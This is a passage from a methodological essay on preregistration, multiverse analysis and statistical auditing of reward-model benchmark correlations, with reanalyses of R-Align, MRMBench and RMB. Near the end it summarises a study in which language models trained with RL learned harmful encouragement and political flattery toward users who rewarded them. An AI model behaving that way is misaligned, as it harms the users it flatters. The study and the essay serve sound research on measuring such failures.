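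Vaccaro also allows staged plans, in which researchers specify how they will react to early results. For example, the team could plan to collect another 4,000 votes per policy if the standard error of the win rates exceeds half their spread. This rule depends on the noise and not on the correlation, so it doesn't favour a positive result.

### Uses in machine learning

Preregistration is still uncommon in machine learning, although researchers have experimented with it for several years and NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* argued that researchers have an incentive to beat the best existing score and tend to leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures. The 2020 papers appeared in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* and covered subjects such as active learning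 and 3D scan analysis. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* then proposed a full review cycle in which authors submit a protocol without results and run the experiments after acceptance.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language research, mentioned preregistration. Two of those shared a preregistration of their own. To encourage the practice, they wrote lists of questions for researchers to answer before several kinds of study. For an error analysis, for instance, researchers would state which errors they expect and how they will sample the outputs.

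Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two-phase form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one approach, and would probably otherwise have tried both classification and regression and kept the better one. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. When the researchers asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three of the six students described going back to the test data, which would bias the final estimate. The study was small and its sessions lasted 90 minutes, but it suggests that filling in a form doesn't by itself teach people why the plan matters.

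Several studies from 2026 preregistered their evaluations of language models. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, pass criteria, prompts and scoring scripts in a version-control repository before collecting data. If they found a flaw later, they left the original file in place. This is convenient for teams that already keep their code in such a repository. But a repository's owner can rewrite its history, so an outside party should hold a dated copy. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a negative result from a preregistered study, in which language models used as observers proved unreliable.

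Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed registering an analysis and then running it on the first suitable language model released afterwards. They tested this on questions with known answers. In one task, language models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day should be chosen 50% of the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings and counted a result as a "hack" if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 hacks, 32 failed to recur on the next language model. In a second task, detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, 17 of 23 failed to recur. The team also preregistered its own experiment, and the first eligible language model released afterwards reproduced only one of seven earlier hacks.

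The diary result is weaker evidence about biased prompts than it seems. Each test used 100 pairs of days, and random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time. So about 69% of the hacks should disappear on the next language model even if the prompts had no lasting effect. The observed figure was 73%. The result still demonstrates well why committing in advance works, because chance results mostly fail to repeat. The same approach would work for reward models released after a team registers its metric.

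### Registered Reports and evidence from psychology

Preregistering a study doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish it. If journals accept only significant results, the published correlations will be too high even when every team tests a single metric, as in Yarkoni's example from brain imaging.

Registered Reports address this by moving peer review ahead of data collection. In the format that *Practical routes to preregistration* describes, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal can then promise to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan. Authors can add exploratory analyses afterwards. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

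*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The gap is large, but the studies were not randomly assigned to a format. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, or to repeat earlier studies they suspect are wrong. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible explanation, but don't claim to have isolated the cause.

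The evidence for preregistration without prior review is weaker. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered and found neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects, though they had expected both. Registered Reports may differ because a journal's promise to publish removes the incentive to find something significant. Journals also check Registered Reports against the plan, whereas readers of an ordinary preregistered paper have to do this themselves.

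Registered Reports don't seem to be duller or of lower quality than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The Registered Reports scored much higher on rigour and about the same on novelty and creativity. Self-selection is again a concern, because careful researchers may be more willing to use the format. Hofman and colleagues similarly worry that the researchers who would benefit most from preregistration in general may be the least likely to do it.

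### Speed, public outcomes and ignored plans

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses the objection that language research moves too fast for preregistration, since its experiments are much quicker to run than clinical trials. This has some force against Registered Reports, which have to wait for reviewers. But an ordinary plan can be a page long, and van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience it adds little work. Training takes much longer than writing a plan. At two days per PPO run, Malik and colleagues' 16 GPUs would need 40 days for 20 reward models.

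According to Vaccaro, economists who use language models as experimental subjects raise a related objection, that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions without leaving a trace. In metric validation, trying another metric costs almost nothing, but training another policy is expensive. Researchers therefore have a clear deadline for registering, before they train the first policy. Søgaard and colleagues say language research usually lacks such a deadline.

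The objection that outcomes are already known is harder to answer. The outcomes for PPE's nine reward models are public, so researchers who register a plan to analyse them can't prove that they haven't already done so. Søgaard and colleagues note that requiring registration before data collection would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, although most language research reuses existing data. A confirmatory test of a metric needs reward models whose outcomes aren't yet known.

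Researchers can also write vague plans or ignore them. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (Munafò et al., 2017) cites a study in which only 13% of clinical trials published outcomes fully consistent with their registration. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans, about 70% of the papers left out at least one outcome measure. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* notes that such discrepancies may be harder to spot with ordinary preregistration than with Registered Reports.

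A team can avoid vagueness by registering the analysis script along with the text. The script should read a table of metrics and outcomes and print the correlation and the verdict. Running it on shuffled outcomes beforehand would expose most gaps in the plan, such as a missing rule for tied scores.

A plan can also state what happens if the team departs from it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used a strict rule that any recorded deviation reduced every claim to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, and the paper gives no verdict for that study. This rule would be too harsh for most metric studies, since replacing a broken reward model needn't invalidate the rest. It would usually be enough to list the deviations and, where possible, report the result with and without each one.

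Someone could also register many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF makes every registration public after an embargo. These measures increase the risk of being caught, though they don't stop a determined cheat.

### Multiverse analysis of public outcomes

When the outcomes are already public, researchers can run a multiverse analysis instead of committing to a single analysis. They list the reasonable options for each analytic choice, run every combination and report all the results.

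Vaccaro used one to study anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of language model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three language models from different families that all showed anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

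PPE's published figures allow a small multiverse analysis of one claim, that accuracy on the full preference set predicts Arena scores. The analysis varies two choices, the correlation coefficient and whether to leave out one developer, which gives 14 correlations.

| Pool | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All nine reward models | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Without Athene | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Without InternLM2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
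| Without Skywork | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Without OffsetBias | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Without ArmoRM | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Without Nemotron | 0.68 | 0.68 |

All 14 correlations are positive, with a median of 0.71. Twelve lie between 0.67 and 0.83, and the other two exclude Athene. The correlation here depends on the choice of pool but hardly on the choice of coefficient. For RewardBench 2 under PPO, it depends on both, because of the one reward model trained on flipped labels.

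The summary of a multiverse also has to account for the overlap between analyses, because all 14 correlations come from the same nine reward models. The permutation test described earlier can give a single p-value for the whole multiverse if researchers record the median of the 14 correlations in each shuffle instead of the largest. The earlier caution about related reward models applies here too.

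Researchers still decide which options count as defensible. Thomas and colleagues object that a hand-picked set of robustness checks does not bound the error across all the analyses someone could have run. Adding many weak options can also obscure a real effect, and a fragile result can look robust if researchers leave out the options that would expose it. Publishing the data and code lets critics add the options they think are missing.

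Vaccaro suggests preregistering the multiverse, including the rule for combining its results. The team with 20 reward models could keep its primary test and add a fixed grid of analyses. The grid would cover every combination of two correlation coefficients, three ways of combining domains, and the choice of model pool, which would be either the full pool or the pool with one developer's models removed, repeated for each developer. The plan would commit the team to publishing the whole grid and reporting the median and lowest correlations.

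## Judging a published correlation claim

A multiverse analysis needs the metric score and outcome of every reward model. Many papers report these numbers, so a reader can check a published correlation in a spreadsheet without training any models.

### The audit

1. Find n, the number of reward models behind the correlation. Prompts, votes and repeated training runs don't count.
2. Count m, including the domains, coefficients and outcomes that appear only in an appendix.
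3. Check which outcomes the researchers knew when they designed the metric.
4. Look for reward models that share a developer, base model or training recipe, and for any that lie far from the rest.
5. Recompute the correlation without each reward model in turn.
6. Compare the result with the highest correlation that chance would typically produce for the same n and m.

Sometimes n, the number of reward models compared, is enough to judge a correlation claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) infers its benchmark's predictive validity from two reward models. The one with the higher benchmark accuracy produced the better search agent, with 40.2% of its attempts in the top three of seven grades, about ten percentage points more than the other agent. The team graded 512 attempts per agent, so that gap is fairly clear, but even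 a benchmark with no predictive validity would put two reward models in the right order half the time.

If a paper omits the sample size n, you can often work it out from a correlation coefficient and its p-value, as with *PRMB*. The exact value of a Spearman correlation can also be enough, as with *Personalized RewardBench*.

### Leaving out one reward model at a time

A reward model's influence is the change in the correlation when it leaves the pool. Let d_x and d_y be its distances from the pool's average metric score and average outcome. Removing it changes the sum of products in the Pearson formula to

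new sum = old sum − n/(n − 1) × d_x × d_y

The same rule updates the two sums of squares, with d_x² or d_y² in place of the product.

A reward model that is extreme on both the metric and the outcome, like the one that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels, can create a correlation almost by itself. A model with an extreme outcome but an ordinary metric score can hide a strong correlation among the other models, because it adds variation that the metric can't account for.

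Removing one reward model at a time can fail to show that a correlation depends on a group of related models. In PPE, accuracy's correlation with Arena scores is still 0.55 without Athene-RM-70B and 0.65 without Athene-RM-8B, but it is only 0.28 without both. Readers should therefore also check the correlation with whole families of models removed.

### R-Align's claim

Generative reward models write a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy doesn't show whether these models choose for good reasons. In the paper's example, a reward model correctly prefers a comforting answer to a clinical one, but only because the comforting answer has bullet points.

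Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if it is correct and its explanation identifies the same decisive reasons as a reference explanation. If S is the share of correct verdicts with unsound explanations, then

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − S)

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. The team checked its judgments against human ones on 53 examples, all from one reward model, and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90).

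The team then trained policies with PPO, starting from Qwen3-8B, and correlated both metrics with the policies' average score on eight tests. Fidelity did far better on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (human preferences with written comments) | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE's human preference data | 0.220 | 0.963 |

### Finding the seven reward models

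Lai and colleagues describe the pool as "all variants, including Qwen3 and RRM baselines along with our proposed models". Their results table gives policy averages for six reward models. Two are the unmodified language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the other four came from training each of these in two ways. Training rewarded the RLVR versions for every correct verdict, but rewarded the R-Align versions for a correct verdict only if the explanation was also sound.

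The seventh is RRM-32B, an outside reward model whose policy average is missing from the table. Assuming an average of 54.8 reproduces five of the six published correlations to three decimals, so these seven models are almost certainly the pool. The sixth correlation, for fidelity on RewardBench 2, comes out at 0.89 instead of 0.924, and I can't explain the difference using the published scores.

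The HelpSteer3 scores and policy averages are:

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| RLVR-8B | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| R-Align-8B | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| RLVR-14B | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| R-Align-14B | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | 54.8 (inferred) |

The inferred score of 54.8 is slightly above the untrained policy's 53.9, although the team says RRM-32B's policy collapsed during training. The score may come from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse, or the training curves may average the tests differently. A stated rule for choosing checkpoints would settle this.

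### The correlations without RRM-32B

With all seven reward models, the Pearson formula gives

fidelity: r = 89.40 / √(325.07 × 27.39) ≈ 0.947

accuracy: r = 6.34 / √(10.95 × 27.39) ≈ 0.366

RRM-32B lies 11.81 points below the average fidelity and 3.83 points below the average policy score. Removing it therefore lowers fidelity's sum of products by 7/6 × 11.81 × 3.83 ≈ 52.77, from 89.40 to 36.63. Updating the other sums in the same way gives

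fidelity: r = 36.63 / √(162.23 × 10.29) ≈ 0.90

accuracy: r = 8.51 / √(10.67 × 10.29) ≈ 0.81

Removing RRM-32B more than doubles accuracy's correlation with policy scores because the model has slightly above-average accuracy but produces the worst policy. The model accounts for more than 60% of the variation in policy scores, and accuracy predicts none of that variation.

The table repeats the calculation for every reward model:

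| Left out | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| RLVR-8B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| R-Align-8B | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RLVR-14B | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| R-Align-14B | −0.12 | 0.91 |
| RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Fidelity's correlation stays between 0.90 and 0.99, so that result largely holds. Accuracy's correlation ranges from −0.12 to 0.81, which makes 0.37 a poor summary of how well accuracy predicts policy quality.

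The contrast between the metrics depends mostly on RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, removing this model shrinks the gap between the metrics' correlations from 0.58 to 0.08. Williams' test gives p ≈ 0.07 with all seven reward models and p ≈ 0.61 with the remaining six. Without RRM-32B, accuracy has the higher Spearman correlation, 0.81 against 0.71.

The pattern is the same but weaker on the other two benchmarks. Without RRM-32B, accuracy rises to 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE, while fidelity falls to 0.81 and 0.92. Fidelity still leads on both, but by much less than in the published figures.

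### Circular design in R-Align

The number of comparisons is not the main problem. The team defined three metrics (accuracy, fidelity and the share of unsound explanations) and used three benchmarks, giving nine combinations. With seven reward models, the best of nine independent metrics with no predictive value would typically reach a correlation of 0.61, far below 0.947. Taken at face value, the HelpSteer3 result would remain significant after Bonferroni correction for about 40 comparisons.

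But correction can't fix the order of the work. Lai and colleagues first trained policies with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which have nearly the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. They then read the two reward models' explanations, found that RRM-32B's were more often unsound, and built a metric around this difference. RRM-32B later became one of the seven points used to validate that metric.

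Removing RRM-32B does discard the kind of failure that fidelity is meant to detect. RRM-32B is a bad reward model that accuracy missed, which was a good reason to look for a better metric. But the team designed fidelity to explain this failure, so explaining it is not a successful prediction.

A mismatch between the reward model and the policy could also have contributed to RRM-32B's result. The policy is Qwen3-8B, and unlike RRM-32B, the other six reward models are Qwen3 models or versions trained from them. Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different line than the policy did poorly in PPO.

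The two R-Align models have the highest fidelity because the team trained them for it, and they also produced the two best policies. The team used RRM-32B's failure to motivate the fidelity metric. Without these three models, four reward models remain. Among those four, accuracy correlates with the policy average at 0.92 and fidelity at 0.42. Four points are far too few to conclude that accuracy is the better metric, but they don't support the claim that fidelity is better.

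The matched training runs are better evidence. R-Align and RLVR models start from the same language model and train with the same settings, but the R-Align versions produced policies that scored 2.1 points higher at 8B and 2.3 at 14B. Training on sound explanations therefore seems to help, although each comparison has only one published result per method. It is less clear that fidelity can rank reward models that differ in other ways. For example, RLVR training lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy scored 0.3 points higher.

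A held-out test could start with reward models that have benchmark scores but no published policy in this comparison. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 is a useful candidate because its HelpSteer3 accuracy (72.5%) is lower than all seven reward models' but its fidelity (47.2%) is higher than five of theirs. Lines fitted to the seven reward models predict a policy average of about 60 from fidelity and 58 from accuracy. One policy wouldn't settle the question, since training noise could easily be a point or two, but a dozen reward models chosen for similar disagreements might.

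### MRMBench and the ten related reward models

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRMBench in *Probing Preference Representations*. It examines a reward model's internal representation of a response instead of its score. For each of six qualities, such as harmlessness or verbosity, the team freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier on that representation. If the classifier can tell harmful from harmless responses, the reward model has captured that distinction.

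The validation pool has ten reward models, all trained by the team. They come from two Llama models, each trained on five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. The team used each reward model to train a policy with PPO and measured how often the policy's answers beat those of its starting model. MRMBench's correlation with this win rate was above 0.8 for every quality. For overall performance, Huo and colleagues compare five scores:

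| Score | Correlation | Published p-value | p-value for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| *RM-Bench* | 0.78 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| MRMBench | 0.89 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| MRMBench + RewardBench | 0.90 | 0.0046 | 0.0004 |
| MRMBench + *RM-Bench* | 0.92 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The last column uses the standard Pearson test. For a fixed pool, a higher correlation has a lower p-value in this test, yet the published p-value for 0.90 is about ten times the one for 0.89. Some of these figures must therefore come from a different pool or test, or contain an error. MRMBench's own p-value is close to what the test gives for ten reward models.

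The family contains at least 16 correlations: one for each of the six qualities, three from a human evaluation, the five above, and two for fairness and ethics that the team added later. The benchmark also has easy and hard versions, and the main analysis uses the hard one. This search is too small to explain a correlation of 0.89 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.97).

The greater concern is that these reward models are closely related. They differ only in their base model and amount of training data, so any two quantities that improve with more data will correlate. The number of training pairs might predict the win rate well, so it would make a useful baseline. RewardBench's correlation of 0.34 shows that not every benchmark correlates strongly in this pool, which counts in MRMBench's favour. MRMBench's lead over RM-Bench is less certain, because the difference between their correlations (0.89 and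 0.78) has a p-value of about 0.34 if the two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.80.

The team apparently didn't fit the benchmark to policy outcomes, so its design is less circular than that of the fidelity score. But none of the additional checks adds new reward models. The human evaluation covers the same policies, and the fairness and ethics tests use the same ten reward models. Training policies with some of the many outside reward models on the leaderboard would be a much stronger test.

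### RMB and a missing pool size

*RMB* (2024) is an earlier benchmark for helpfulness and harmlessness. It contains ordinary pairs and lists in which a reward model must rank the best response above all the others. To validate it, the researchers had reward models choose the best of five responses, then scored the chosen responses on three outside tests. They report that RMB correlated positively with the outcomes, that the lists generally correlated better than the pairs, and that RewardBench correlated poorly.

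The validation section lists the pool as rm₁ to rmₙ without giving n. The conference slides from Fudan NLP Lab repeat the three findings but don't give n either. Without n, readers can't tell from the chart of Spearman correlations whether the benchmarks differ by more than chance would produce.

The number of comparisons is unclear too. The researchers compared two formats and a rival benchmark across several outside tests and policy models, and they matched the policy models to each test's difficulty. This matching is reasonable, like RewardBench 2's use of a weaker language model, but it is another choice that could affect the correlations. To their credit, they report that weighting each pair by how consistently two large language models agreed on the better response did not improve the correlation.

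The validation covers only reward models that output a score. The researchers omitted PPO because it was slow and unstable. Best-of-N was a reasonable first check in 2024. The researchers describe no later test on new reward models.

Another correlation in the paper shows why readers should check how researchers chose a pool of models. Among the top ten reward models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings correlate at −0.57, which the researchers read as a trade-off between the two goals. If they chose the ten by average score, the selection itself would produce some of this correlation, because a model with a mediocre helpfulness score can reach the top ten only if its harmlessness score is high, and vice versa. Keeping the top half of a large list by average score would produce a correlation of about −0.47 even if the two scores were unrelated.

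### Intervals and leave-one-out ranges in practice

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports much more of what a reader needs to judge its claim. It tests whether existing benchmarks predict which language models learn harmful behaviour during reinforcement learning. This is a related question, but the unit of analysis is the language model rather than the reward model.

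The team trained 11 language models in three simulated settings, with three random seeds each. Some simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement or political flattery, while others preferred sound advice. The outcome was how much more harmfully a model treated the first group than the second.

For its three main predictors, the team published two robustness checks. One is a bootstrap interval, which comes from recalculating the correlation many times with one randomly drawn seed per language model. The other is the range of correlations after leaving out each language model in turn. Three of the nine results are:

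| Predictor and setting | Spearman correlation | Bootstrap 95% interval | Leave-one-out range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, therapy chatbot | −0.84 | −0.84 to −0.57 | −0.94 to −0.82 |
| Sycophancy benchmark, personal advice | −0.87 | −0.87 to −0.45 | −0.94 to −0.86 |
| Sycophancy benchmark, political questions | −0.57 | −0.76 to −0.36 | −0.03 to 0.44 |

Higher scores on the sycophancy benchmark mean less flattery, so a negative correlation means the less sycophantic models learned less harmful behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues call this relationship robust for personal advice. They don't call it robust for political questions, even though the bootstrap interval excluded zero, because leaving out one model could remove or reverse the relationship.

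The bootstrap varies the seeds but keeps the same 11 language models, so it measures only training noise. An approximate Fisher interval for the correlation of −0.84, which treats the models as a sample, runs from −0.96 to −0.48. In a separate analysis of 15,636 responses in the same paper, the team did resample whole language models, because responses from the same model tend to be alike.

The political results also contain an inconsistency, which readers can spot only because the team published both the main correlations and the leave-one-out ranges. On average, leaving out one of 11 points keeps nine tenths of the original covariance, so at least one leave-one-out correlation should be close to −0.57 or stronger, but the published range stops at −0.03. The ranges for the other two predictors in this setting also don't include their main correlations, so the two tables may come from different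 versions of the data.

The main table contains 54 correlations (nine predictors and six outcomes), with no correction for multiple comparisons. The strong sycophancy result for personal advice would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.03, but many of the weaker starred results would not.

### What a paper should report

The most useful item is a table with every reward model's metric scores and outcome. Lai and colleagues published nearly all of theirs, which made it possible to recover the missing value and test their claim. A complete report would include:

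- the number of reward models, their names, and the rule for including them
- each reward model's developer, base model and main training data
- every metric score and outcome for each reward model, in a file that readers can download
- the number of metrics, domains, coefficients and outcomes tried, including discarded ones
- the outcomes that the researchers had seen when they designed or revised the metric
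- the training algorithm, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing checkpoints
- a confidence interval that treats reward models as the unit of analysis, and a p-value corrected for the full family of comparisons
- the range of correlations after leaving out each reward model, and after leaving out each family
- a direct test of the difference, if the paper claims that one metric predicts better than another
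- the result on held-out reward models, or a statement that the researchers did not test any
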